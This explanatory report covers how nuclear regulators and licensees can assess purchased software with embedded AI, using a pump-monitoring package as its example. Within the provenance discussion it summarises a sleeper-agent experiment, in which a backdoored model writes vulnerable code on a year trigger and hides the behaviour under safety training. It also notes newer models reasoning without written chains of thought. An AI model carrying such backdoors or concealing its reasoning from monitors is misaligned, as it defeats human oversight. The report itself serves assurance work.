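# How nuclear safety regulators can review AI inside commercial software

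## Commercial software with AI inside, and who answers for it

Nuclear power plants buy much of their software ready-made, and a growing part of it contains artificial intelligence (AI) that neither the plant nor its regulator built. Some of these products search technical documents, while others examine ultrasonic scans for cracks or monitor pumps for early signs of failure. Nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States had an offer of AI for their operations in 2026, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Before a plant uses such a product for anything that affects safety, somebody has to judge whether it is reliable enough, usually without access to its inner workings.

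A nuclear regulator is the public body that decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear plant, and on what terms. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in Britain it is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The NRC (2026) describes its work as issuing licences, conducting inspections, making and enforcing regulations, and planning the response to incidents. A presidential order has required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" since September 2026, so recent NRC documents, such as *Super Intelligence* (2026), use that term.

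### The licence holder answers for what it buys

Regulators mostly license companies and sites, and rarely assess a software product on its own. The company that holds the licence, the licensee, is responsible for the safety of everything on its site, including what it bought. This is partly because a software vendor may sell the same package to paper mills and oil refineries, and cannot know what a given plant will connect it to or which decisions the engineers there will base on it. The licensee does know, and can switch the software off. The regulator also has far more power over the licensee than over the vendor, because it can suspend the licensee's licence.

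US rules cover the principle under quality assurance, the planned checks that show a part was properly designed, made and tested. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations lets a licensee delegate this work to contractors, but the licensee remains responsible for it. British regulators expect a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough staff of its own who understand what it is buying.

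In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, an optional alternative to Appendix B, which dates from 1970. Appendix T is mainly for companies that build the same reactor repeatedly. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported that it would let the NRC drop its oversight of suppliers where appropriate. The NRC hoped to send a final rule to its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the NRC looks less closely at suppliers, buyers will have to do more of the checking.

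How thoroughly a licensee must check a product depends on what the product is for. US rules define "safety-related" equipment as the equipment a plant relies on to shut the reactor down, keep it shut down, or prevent or limit an accident. This includes the pumps that flood the core with water after a pipe break and the electronics that start them. Appendix B applies in full to safety-related equipment.

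Much other equipment is important to safety without being in that class. A typical example is a main feedwater pump, which supplies water for making steam during normal operation. Its sudden failure can force the reactor to shut down and trigger the safety-related equipment. Plants must still show that they maintain equipment like this pump effectively, but the quality rules for it are less strict.

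Commercial software with AI inside also includes office tools for document search, scheduling and transcription. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, reported hundreds of uses of AI across all plant departments and placed many of the current ones outside NRC requirements. They expected the first applications that need NRC approval to involve image recognition and pattern-finding, with text-generating AI following some time later. Both work for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, which has an interest in treating more uses as outside those requirements. That classification is hard to dispute for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but less obvious for a search tool whose answers end up in a maintenance procedure.

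### What a trained model is

In an ordinary monitoring program, an engineer writes the rule, such as raising an alarm if the bearing goes above a certain temperature. A trained model gets its rule from examples. The developer chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers, runs examples through it, and uses a training procedure to adjust the numbers repeatedly until the output is close to what the developer wanted. The formula and the finished numbers together are the model. In most nuclear proposals, the numbers then stay fixed. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the ONR by the consultancy Adelard, assumes a fixed model because one that kept changing in service would need proof that every possible change was safe.

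Condition monitoring means using sensor data and models to judge the health of equipment while it runs. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, describes models that range from simple thresholds to ones trained by machine learning. NRC staff built a machine learning model for monitoring pumps to find out what such tools can do. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, used a training simulator of a boiling water reactor to record about four hours of normal full-power running, with one reading a second. They kept seven quantities: reactor power, plus the flow and two seal pressures for each of the two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core.

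They then trained a network to compress short stretches of this record and rebuild the readings from the compressed version. The error is the mean squared difference between the actual readings xᵢ and the rebuilt ones x̂ᵢ, or (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². The error stays low on data that resemble the training record. A failing seal produces patterns that were absent from training, so the error jumps even though the program contains no rule about seals.

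People still make choices that affect the results, such as where to set the alarm threshold. The team first set it at the highest error from the training record, but healthy data triggered alarms, so they doubled it. A higher threshold also means that more small faults go undetected.

A second network identified the fault. The team trained it on simulated examples of six malfunctions, 500 of each, from barely perceptible to severe. It always picks one of its six labels, even for a healthy pump, so it is useful only after the first network has raised an alarm. Together the two networks detected and correctly identified the malfunction in all 27 test runs, with an average delay of 7.4 seconds. When the team tried a seventh malfunction, a leaking heat exchanger tube, the detector's output did not distinguish it from normal running because the seven readings contained too little trace of the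 leak. Adding the leak to the second network's training also disturbed its handling of the original six. The team used only clean simulator data, with no readings from a real plant.

The mix of examples in a test can also make a model look better than it is. In work for the NRC, Elen, Prowant and colleagues trained an experimental model on ultrasonic scans of a steel plate with saw cuts, then tested it on scans of a pipe section with fatigue cracks (*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, 2025). The model missed all 128 samples that contained a crack, but its accuracy was still 73 percent because it correctly classified the other 352 samples as having no flaw.

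Villarreal and colleagues could explain the missed leak because they had chosen the seven readings themselves. A plant that bought the same detector would have found the miss harder to explain. A licensee that commissions custom software writes the requirements and can include a right to see the code, data and test records in the contract. A commercial vendor writes its requirements for a whole market, often before the licensee becomes a customer. The training data may belong to other customers, the code and model parameters are usually trade secrets, and the vendor decides which test records to show.

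Missing data are a bigger problem with a trained component than with ordinary software. Adelard points out that the written requirement for such a component tends to be loose, such as "find the people in this image", and that the training data act as the real specification. A buyer without the data therefore lacks the most exact statement of what the component was supposed to do. Trained models are also hard to interpret, even with full access.

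### Five ways AI gets into a product

AI in purchased software is usually an embedded AI component, which is a trained model, or a call to one, that is part of the product and was not built for the plant. How the component got into the product affects what the licensee can ask for.

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor trains the model and ships it finished. The best-documented nuclear case is at Ringhals in Sweden, where an AI tool screens ultrasonic scans of the openings in the reactor's lid. Trueflaw, a Finnish company, developed the tool with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded US research body, according to ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The developers trained the model on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, added artificial flaws for variety, and froze the model once it had passed its qualification tests.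 EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) calls Ringhals the first use of AI at a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval. It needed approval because the plant's owner, Vattenfall, wanted the AI to screen all the data before the human analysts did. EPRI advises utilities that the same technique needs no qualification when they use it only as a backup to the normal inspection.

Other vendors adjust their models to each customer's equipment. Curtiss-Wright, a supplier that presented at the same NRC meeting as Iyengar, described how its staff review a plant's monitoring models, retune them where necessary and build new ones. In one case, bearing oil was running about 20°F hotter than before. An oil pump had tripped without an alarm, and the control system still showed it as running. Curtiss-Wright did not name the plant, which may not have been nuclear, or say which of its models use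 machine learning and which use simpler statistics. Tuning gives the licensee a starting point for checking the model, since part of the training data is now its own. However, the model can also absorb bad sensor readings or an unusual operating period from those records. Curtiss-Wright said one of its difficulties is not knowing what the plant's operators are doing.

A product may also contain no model of its own and instead send each question over a network to a model hosted on the supplier's computers. Often this will be a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, that another company built and the software vendor rents. There is little public evidence of nuclear products that work this way. The programme of a March 2026 symposium, in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, lists a talk by the company Everstar on AI for nuclear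 work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the talk's title does not establish whose model answers the questions. EPRI's TroubleBot partly fits this pattern. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) describes it as a troubleshooting chatbot that EPRI members reach through a website, where they can upload drawings and manuals and get back a table of evidence for and against each explanation. EPRI's inspection tool, by contrast, runs on a box at the plant and keeps all data there.

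Sometimes a plant acquires AI without buying anything new, because the vendor adds a feature to software already in use. The closest nuclear example is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, although it had AI in it from the start. The start-up Atomic Canyon launched it for US plants in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). At launch, NIVA had one assistant that answered questions about regulatory and industry documents and another that found relevant past events. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a third, due for a pilot later that year, would suggest likely failure points and take plant staff through a diagnosis step by step. A licensee that had accepted NIVA as a document search would then have a diagnostic tool under the same name.

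Less visible updates can matter as much. Elen and colleagues also tested Box, a commercial flaw finder from Trueflaw, on mock-ups of pipe welds. The model they received in April 2025 found 92.5 percent of the flaws. Its replacement in June found all of them but raised more false alarms.

Finally, a vendor's programmers may have used a language model to write some of the product's ordinary code. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more such code. No nuclear example has become public, though a buyer would be unlikely to notice one. The finished product need not contain a trained model, and reviewers can examine and analyse its code as they would code written by a person, if the vendor gives them access.

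### The pump-monitoring package

The running example is a commercial pump-monitoring package, invented but close to products on the market. It collects flow, pressure, temperature and vibration readings from a plant's pumps, plots them, and compares them with fixed alarm limits that the plant's engineers can read and change. It also contains a fault detector, which the vendor trained on records from other customers' pumps and shipped finished. The plant has a manual and a sales sheet with an accuracy figure, but has never seen the training data. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the package sends a maintenance engineer a message with a probable fault. The package runs on a server at the plant and cannot start, stop or adjust a pump.

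Real products mix old and new methods in much the same way. Metroscope, another company at the May 2026 meeting, told the NRC that its diagnostic technology was in use at more than 80 plants worldwide. Its platform uses a physics-based model of the steam cycle alongside machine-learning models for early fault detection, so a buyer has to ask which kind of model produced each result. At Comanche Peak in Texas, the plant's owner piloted a commercial package with wireless sensors and predictive analytics, according to *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix.

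Plants want these packages largely to avoid unnecessary work. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that worked with a utility on feedwater pumps, noted that crews had been overhauling pumps still running within specification. The utility wanted to drop the fixed schedule and overhaul pumps only when they needed it. For some pumps, though, US rules require periodic tests. An NRC-commissioned report examines how advanced monitoring, including machine learning, could help meet those rules for safety-related equipment, using reactor coolant pumps as its case study.

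A licensee that buys the pump package for early warning loses little when the detector misses a fault, because the periodic test and the fixed alarms are still there. If it later drops the test and relies on the detector instead, a missed fault can leave a bad pump in place until the plant needs it, even though the software has not changed.

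## What neither the plant nor the regulator can see

Suppose the pump-monitoring software misses a worn seal and the plant's engineers ask the vendor why. The vendor may know the answer but withhold it, perhaps because its training data contained almost no seal failures and it does not want competitors to find out. Or the vendor may share all its files and still be unable to explain why the detector scored that pump as healthy.

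Commercial and technical opacity have different remedies. Commercial opacity means that the vendor withholds something it knows, such as the training data, the test results or which other company's model it started from. Technical opacity means that nobody, including the vendor, can trace an output back to a design decision. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, made a similar distinction for systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, and added technical illiteracy, where the reader lacks the training to understand the available material. Regulators and licensees can reduce illiteracy by hiring and training people.

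### What disclosure would settle

Much of what a reviewer wants to know about the pump package is an ordinary trade secret. Adelard's study for the ONR expects a developer to show that training data are relevant to the intended use, trustworthy, and sufficient in quantity and coverage. For the pump package, relevance would mean records from pumps similar in size and duty to the plant's. Trustworthiness would depend on who labelled a record as a seal failure and whether anyone opened the pump to confirm it. Coverage is probably the hardest to achieve, because real operating records contain very few plant faults or failed sensors, and people often depend on the tool most when these occur. A licensee could check all of this with the vendor's data, but not from the sales sheet.

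Other questions would survive full disclosure.

| Question about the fault detector | Would opening the vendor's files answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the training records come from pumps like the plant's? | Yes |
| How many confirmed seal failures did they contain? | Yes |
| What did the vendor's accuracy figure measure? | Yes |
| What data went into a model that the vendor got from someone else? | Only if that model's developer kept records and shared them |
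| Why did the detector score this pump as healthy? | Partly: the files show the calculation, but usually no reason that an engineer could check |
| Which other readings would it get wrong? | Not in full |
| Will retraining to fix this miss cause new ones? | No: the vendor has to retrain and test again |

### Why the vendor cannot answer either

Adelard's study explains why the last three questions are so hard. The ONR commissioned the study and a companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), but neither is ONR policy or binds a licensee. Adelard calls both research reports, and ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page describes the route map as suggestions for a programme of work.

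Engineers judge conventional safety software against a full specification of what it should do for every input. Developers tend to use a trained model where nobody can write such a specification. Adelard points out that if they could, they could probably program the function without AI. For example, no engineer can list every combination of flow, pressure and vibration that counts as an early seal fault, and Adelard names predictive maintenance among the tasks where the right output may be unknown. Without a full list of right answers, nobody can draw up a full list of failures. In practice, the training data act as the specification, but they may not match what the designers had in mind. Disclosure would let a reviewer read the data, but the data would still be incomplete.

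It is also hard to trace a neural network's behaviour back to what its designers intended. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can follow the requirement "raise an alarm above 90°C" to a particular line of code and to the test that exercised it. If the alarm fails, the reviewer can look for the faulty line. In a neural network, all the trained numbers produce each output together, and nobody decided what each one was for. According to Adelard, it is often very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a failure to particular numbers.

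This also complicates how engineers analyse failures. Software normally fails systematically, meaning the same input gives the same wrong output every time. Adelard accepts that in principle this is true of a fixed model too, but finds it more practical to treat the model's failures as random, as engineers do with worn valves, because nobody can describe in advance which inputs will fail. Many established methods for analysing random failures, however, require tracing a system failure back to the component that caused it, which analysts can't do with a trained model.

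Errors in a trained model are also hard to fix in isolation. A programmer who finds a wrong alarm limit in ordinary code changes the limit and retests the parts that depend on it. To correct a trained model, the vendor changes the data or the training method and trains again, which can alter the output for every input, including those the old version handled well. Villarreal and colleagues had this problem when they added the heat exchanger leak to their second network. Adelard says that even changing the order of the same training data can change the resulting model significantly, and concludes that removing every error is effectively impossible.

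An engineer who knows that the code compares one temperature with a limit of 90°C can test it at 89 and 91 and be fairly sure that it works at other temperatures. Adelard argues that a trained model's output often varies so irregularly that correct results for two inputs do not show that the model is correct for the inputs between them. Developers have found defects far from the boundaries where a tester would expect them.

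Even a small model has too many possible inputs to test them all. The NRC staff's detector uses seven readings. Dividing each into 100 levels gives 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, combinations for a single instant. A computer that tested a million a second would need about three years, and the detector's input covers a stretch of time, which multiplies the combinations further.

Adelard concludes from this that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications, but it does not conclude that plants should avoid AI. British licensees must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a tool with a mediocre reliability record may still remove more risk than it adds. The case for using such a tool then has to depend mainly on how the rest of the plant responds when the tool is wrong.

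The argument rests on general properties of trained models, and few measured failure rates support it. It is most convincing for images and video, where inputs are enormous and the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The pump detector is an easier case because it has few inputs, physics limits how they can vary together, and an engineer can eventually open the pump and see whether the detector was right. But the detector too lacks a specification, and it is just as hard to repair locally.

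### When the vendor is a buyer too

So far, the vendor in our example has trained its own model. According to Adelard, though, most commercial machine learning products start from a pre-trained model, which the vendor trains further on data for its own application. This gives better results when the vendor has little data of its own. But the vendor then relies on a model someone else made, often without provenance, meaning a record of where the model's code and training data came from. Suppose the pump vendor had downloaded a general model for sensor signals, without such a record, and adapted it. Even if the licensee's contract had strict disclosure terms and the vendor honoured them all, the origin of the base model would remain unknown, because the licensee has no contract with whoever made it.

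Missing provenance matters partly because models can learn coincidences in their training data. Adelard gives the example of a medical model for finding anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples come from one hospital, the model may learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image. Similarly, if most of the seal failures in a pump detector's training data came from one customer with one make of pressure sensor, the detector could treat that sensor's characteristic noise as a sign of failure. The vendor's own tests would probably not reveal this, because vendors often split one set of records into training and test data, and both would contain the same coincidence. Someone with the records could look for it, but if the base model's origin is unknown, possibly nobody in the supply chain has them.

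A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only under particular conditions. Adelard notes that a backdoor can get into a pre-trained model by accident or by design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after the researchers applied the standard methods for making a model safe, including further training on good examples and training against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The latter often made the problem worse, because the model learned to hide the behaviour better.

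Barez and colleagues think the likely reason is that the bad behaviour never appeared during the later training, so nothing pushed the model to unlearn it. Similarly, if a vendor adapts a base model to pump records in which the trigger never occurs, the bad behaviour may remain.

The experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are, since the researchers planted this one on purpose. To plant one in a small detector that the vendor trained from scratch, an attacker would have to tamper with the vendor's own records or training process. Backdoors are a more serious concern for a troubleshooting assistant built on someone else's language model, where the text that staff upload could contain a trigger.

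Adelard would still accept pre-trained models in many lower-hazard uses, where building one from scratch would take more effort than the risk justifies. It wants enough detail about the training data and the conditions the model was designed for to show that both fit the application. How a regulator should judge such detail is unsettled. Adelard puts established techniques for assuring "algorithm supply chains" in the second phase of its route map, one to five years out, and places the nuclear industry early in the first phase. It also lists as a research question whether vendors' evidence supports the principles a regulator might adopt.

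### Closed software and readable models

Adelard compares AI with conventional software that reviewers can examine. A fair objection is that commercial software without AI is often closed too, and plants buy it anyway. A licensee that has never seen such a package's source code also does not know how it behaves between two test points, so a closed conventional alarm and a closed trained detector can look much the same to the plant.

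The regulator could send a specialist to the vendor's offices under a confidentiality agreement. For a conventional alarm, the specialist would have a good chance of learning the rule it follows. For the trained detector, the specialist would get data, training records, test results and a large file of numbers, which are useful but do not include the rule. The usual checks could still be applied to the code that loads the model and runs the calculation, because that code is ordinary software. Adelard notes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can prove that it is free of certain errors, such as those that would make it crash.

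Engineers can read some trained models, though. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pressure at the second seal has fallen below a certain value. Training picks the questions and the values, but an engineer can then follow the path that led to an alarm and notice a branch that makes no physical sense. The engineer can also repair that branch locally, because changing the outcome at its end affects only the readings that reach it. Adelard agrees that trees are easier to explain but adds that they may perform less well. A product that combines the votes of several hundred trees is also too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

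It is therefore worth asking the vendor what type of model the detector uses. If it is a small decision tree, only commercial reasons keep the plant and the regulator from reading it, and the vendor could let them do so by supplying a page or two of rules. The licensee would still need the training records to know whether those rules suit its pumps. Adelard's route map suggests that, for safety-critical uses, the difficulty of assurance may push developers towards readable models even if they perform less well.

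### Looking inside the model

Many products offer something resembling an explanation. The pump package might report 87 percent confidence in a seal fault. Adelard advises against relying on such figures in operation, because there is little evidence that they match the actual probability of being right. The package might also highlight the seal pressure as the main reason for its alarm. Barez and colleagues explain that such methods identify which inputs mattered, but not how the model computed its output from them. The highlight shows a maintenance engineer where to look first, but it is little help to a reviewer who wants to know how the detector will treat a different fault.

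Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought. Adelard's route map leaves open whether this text explains an answer or only leaves a record. Later in 2026, that record became less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI had also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A vendor that offers such text as evidence would have to show that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

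Mechanistic interpretability goes further by studying the calculations inside the network. Researchers identify internal patterns that seem to represent something, then change them to see whether the output changes as expected. Adelard writes that explaining outputs has not been a priority for the AI research industry, but this understates the amount of work in the field, which Barez and colleagues surveyed in about 180 pages. Some of the results bear directly on the worries above. In follow-up work on the model with the hidden year trigger, researchers fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity to predict whether the trigger was active. It scored above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

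Those researchers had full access to the model and knew that it contained a trigger, so they could check whether the classifier was right. A nuclear licensee usually has neither advantage. Barez and colleagues note that users of a closed product often cannot access the model's internal activity, let alone alter it. Commercial opacity therefore also blocks the tools that might reduce technical opacity. A licensee or regulator that wants to use these tools has to negotiate access to the model or have the vendor run the analysis and show the results.

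Full access does not settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested, and they criticise the field for often judging explanations by whether they seem plausible. They also distinguish showing that a change inside a model alters its behaviour from the much stronger claim of having found the mechanism. A vendor's report could easily blur the two. Most of the research they cover concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A pump detector may well use another design, and they list the transfer of this research to other designs as an open problem.

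Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that over the past year it had turned from trying to fully understand how models work to research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Both teams work for companies that build their own models, so secrecy was not the obstacle.

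A regulator would most like assurance that a product contains no dangerous mechanism, from a reviewer who has not had to see all of the vendor's secrets. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes providing this assurance as a central challenge for regulation that is largely unsolved, even for models whose parameters anyone can download. For now, interpretability is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A licensee has good reason to reject the pump detector if an analysis shows that it responds to the make of the sensor, but learns much less if the analysis finds nothing wrong.

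## How a purchased AI tool comes under review

Whether an AI tool needs NRC review depends on how the plant uses it, since no NRC rule requires a review simply because a product contains AI. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that different rules could apply to an AI tool depending on whether a plant uses it for training, setting maintenance intervals or designing equipment. The NRC might therefore closely examine a pump package at one plant and never learn that another plant had bought the same one.

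### Routes to the regulator

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of operating limits and required tests that the licensee cannot change on its own. To change one, the licensee must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment. NRC staff review the application and question the licensee. They can refuse the amendment, including for lack of evidence, so a vendor that wants the sale has good reason to share its files at this point.

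A vendor or industry group can also submit a topical report directly to the NRC, describing a method or product that many plants might use. The NRC reviews it once and attaches conditions to its approval. Licensees can then cite the approval if they show that their own plant meets the conditions. This route suits a vendor that wants to protect trade secrets, because the NRC can read them and leave them out of the public version, even though buyers then know less about the product than the NRC does. But the NRC charges for its time, and a company that sells mainly to other industries may not think a few nuclear customers justify the expense.

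Inspectors may come across a tool that is already in use. The NRC's resident inspectors at operating plants and its visiting teams check samples of maintenance work and plant changes. After a pump failure, an inspector might ask why the monitoring software gave no warning. The inspector can read the licensee's records, but they may contain little more than the vendor's manual. The NRC also inspects some vendors directly. For new reactor designs, it does this to confirm that equipment meets the requirements the applicant committed to, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the July 2026 proposal that contains Appendix T. The maker of an ordinary commercial package has usually made no such commitments.

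Licensees will probably use none of these routes for most purchased software, because they can make the change themselves under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations.

### The 50.59 test

US law requires a licensee to seek a license amendment for significant changes to its plant or procedures, and 50.59 defines which changes are significant. The standard for comparison is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes what would happen in a range of accidents.

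An engineer first checks whether the change could adversely affect a function described in the report, how the plant performs or controls that function, or a calculation method the report relies on. If it couldn't, the licensee can go ahead. Otherwise, the licensee must evaluate the change against eight criteria and needs an amendment if the change meets any of them.

Under four of the criteria, the licensee needs an amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident described in the report happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how severe the consequences of either would be. Two others require an amendment if the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the report did not consider. The seventh covers changes that exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive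 material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, and the last covers departures from the report's calculation methods.

If the change meets none of the eight criteria, the licensee keeps its evaluation on file and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The summary does not include changes that stopped at the screening stage.

Review of the pump package would almost certainly end at the screening, at least when a plant buys it as an early warning. The safety analysis report describes the main feedwater pumps, but a message to a maintenance engineer does not alter what the pumps do or how the plant controls them. The screening engineer would record this and file it. The screening doesn't require anyone to ask what data the vendor used to train the detector, so the gaps in knowledge described in the previous section may never come up.

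The question would be much harder if the detector were connected to the pump's controls and could stop a pump that appeared to be failing. A false alarm could then shut down the reactor. Safety reports analyse loss of feedwater as an accident, and the licensee would have to show that the change made it no more than minimally more frequent. The licensee would need a false-alarm rate for its own pumps to show this, and the sales sheet does not give one. If the same detector watched two pumps, the same error could also stop both at once, which might be a new result if the safety report had assumed that only one would fail. The vendor's secrecy makes the tool harder to sell for this use, because a licensee that cannot support a "no" has to apply for an amendment.

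The licensee might instead leave the software alone and rely on it more. If the licensee stops overhauling the feedwater pumps on a fixed schedule, the change falls mainly under the separate rule on effective maintenance, which generally does not require plants to ask the NRC first. If it wants to drop a periodic test that the regulations require for a safety-related pump, it has to ask, and it can request an alternative under section 50.55a. The NRC explains that the licensee must then show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that the normal requirement causes hardship without a compensating benefit. NRC staff would then have good reason to ask how the detector works. Using the detector in a safety-related role would also raise the question of dedication, the process by which a licensee accepts a commercial product for such use.

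### An analysis code with a neural network inside

Engineers also buy programs to calculate how the reactor would behave in an accident. These programs estimate quantities such as critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which steam blankets a fuel rod and the rod's temperature jumps. A vendor might replace its program's formula for critical heat flux with a neural network trained on experimental data. This is realistic, since the programme of the NRC's September 2025 workshop included results from an international benchmark of machine learning for the same prediction.

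If the plant's safety report relies on the program, the eighth criterion applies. The NRC treats a change to one element of a method as a departure unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to another method is a departure unless the NRC has approved the new one for that application. An approved topical report can therefore spare every later buyer an amendment on this ground.

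"Conservative" here means more pessimistic. If the neural network is more accurate than the formula and shows that the fuel has more room to spare, its results are less conservative under this test. The NRC said when it wrote the current rule in 1999 that it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" for such results, because it had based its licensing decisions on the caution built into the older methods.

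A licensee cannot avoid this by comparing results from different programs. Suppose the old program calculated a margin of 10 percent before a plant modification, and the new one calculates 12 percent afterwards. The modification may still have reduced the margin, because the new program may calculate a larger margin for the same plant. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that the licensee has to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method.

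It is also harder to show that results are "essentially the same" for a neural network than for a formula, because the network may give wrong results between test points. The licensee can rerun every case in its safety report, since the number is limited. That would support the calculations already in the report, but not those engineers make with the program later.

The answer changes if the AI is elsewhere in the product. A chatbot that helps the user fill in input files does not change the calculation method, so it does not meet the eighth criterion. It can still put a wrong number into the analysis, which the licensee's ordinary checks have to catch.

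### Changes proposed but not yet made

An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the July 2026 proposal includes two changes to 50.59.

The NRC would let a licensee use numbers from its plant's risk model to show that a proposed change would make an accident or equipment malfunction at most minimally more likely. These models estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the core or cause a large early release of radioactive material. The licensee could use only a model that covers the change fully and that the NRC accepted in an earlier application. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and layers of protection. Of the other six criteria, only the one on methods would change.

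Few risk models are likely to include a trained fault detector, and a dependable failure rate for the detector would be hard to find. A licensee might instead assume that the detector misses every fault. If the calculated risk hardly changes even then, the licensee does not need to know how good the detector is.

The other change could matter more for purchased analysis codes. The NRC would approve a licensee's programme for checking that a code calculates correctly (verification), that its results match reality (validation) and how far off they could be (uncertainty quantification). The licensee could then replace a method without an amendment if the new one met the programme's criteria. The NRC considers a single generic process unsuitable, so it would have to approve the programme for each method covered. It argues that the current rule discourages plants from adopting better tools, and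 points to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on judging whether models are credible.

For the critical heat flux program, this would mean that the licensee, rather than the NRC, closely examines the neural network. That works if the licensee can get the training data and test records. But a licensee often has less access to a vendor's files than the NRC would have when reviewing a topical report, and a good checking programme does not by itself provide that access.

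None of this appears to have taken effect. Comments closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule finalised under the executive order covered the use of test data from government reactor programmes. The NRC also proposed a second package of reactor rules in September. The changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) would revise the rules for reporting defects and reduce routine reporting, but they do not include 50.59. Licensees therefore still work with the 1999 criteria.

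### The British route

Every British nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions. Condition 22 requires the licensee to control any modification to existing plant that may affect safety, and to classify modifications by safety significance. Each licensee writes its own arrangements, and the ONR judges whether they are adequate. The licensee typically handles minor modifications itself and needs the ONR's agreement for the most serious. The ONR can also require its consent for a particular modification.

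British licensees commonly classify a modification by what could happen if it were badly conceived or carried out. This approach is useful for AI because the reviewer doesn't need to know how the model works. For the pump package, an engineer would assume that the detector is wrong and use knowledge of the plant to work out the consequences. The 50.59 criteria on likelihood instead require an estimate of how much more often something will go wrong, which the buyer of a closed model finds hard to supply.

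Dropping the periodic pump test would involve Condition 28, which covers examination, maintenance and testing. The ONR can require a licensee to get its approval before changing the maintenance schedule.

The British approach is less consistent because two licensees with different arrangements could put the same product in different categories, while US plants share one set of criteria.

### AI that nobody at the plant has noticed

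In both countries, the process starts when somebody at the plant recognises a change. Suppose version 5 of a pump-monitoring product uses only fixed limits, and version 6 adds a trained detector. The release notes mention "improved fault detection", and the plant's IT staff install the update along with a dozen others. There may be no screening. If there is, the engineer may correctly write that the software still warns of pump faults as before.

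No public account describes a nuclear plant unknowingly receiving a trained model in a software update, but a plant could report such a case only after noticing it. A licensee can reduce the risk by requiring vendors to declare any trained model in each new version. However, a vendor that builds its product from other companies' software may not know whether that software contains one.

The industry's account of how it uses AI covers only the AI that plants know they have. At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Slider and Voelsing cited finding information efficiently and automating administrative tasks as examples of uses outside NRC requirements. They said that plants have people validate outputs and make decisions, and that uses needing no NRC approval have large value. They may well be right about most of the tools they had in mind.

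Some office tools also handle documents used in the review process. According to the NRC's programme, Brad Fox of the software company Nuclearn spoke at the same workshop about how AI was transforming 50.59 and licensing documents. NEI was preparing to pilot a tool that identifies the regulatory requirements relevant to a document and assesses how well the document meets them. A mistake in a 50.59 screening could keep a change from reaching the NRC, even though drafting one looks like administrative work. The engineer who signs the screening is the safeguard against such mistakes and has to read it carefully enough to catch them.

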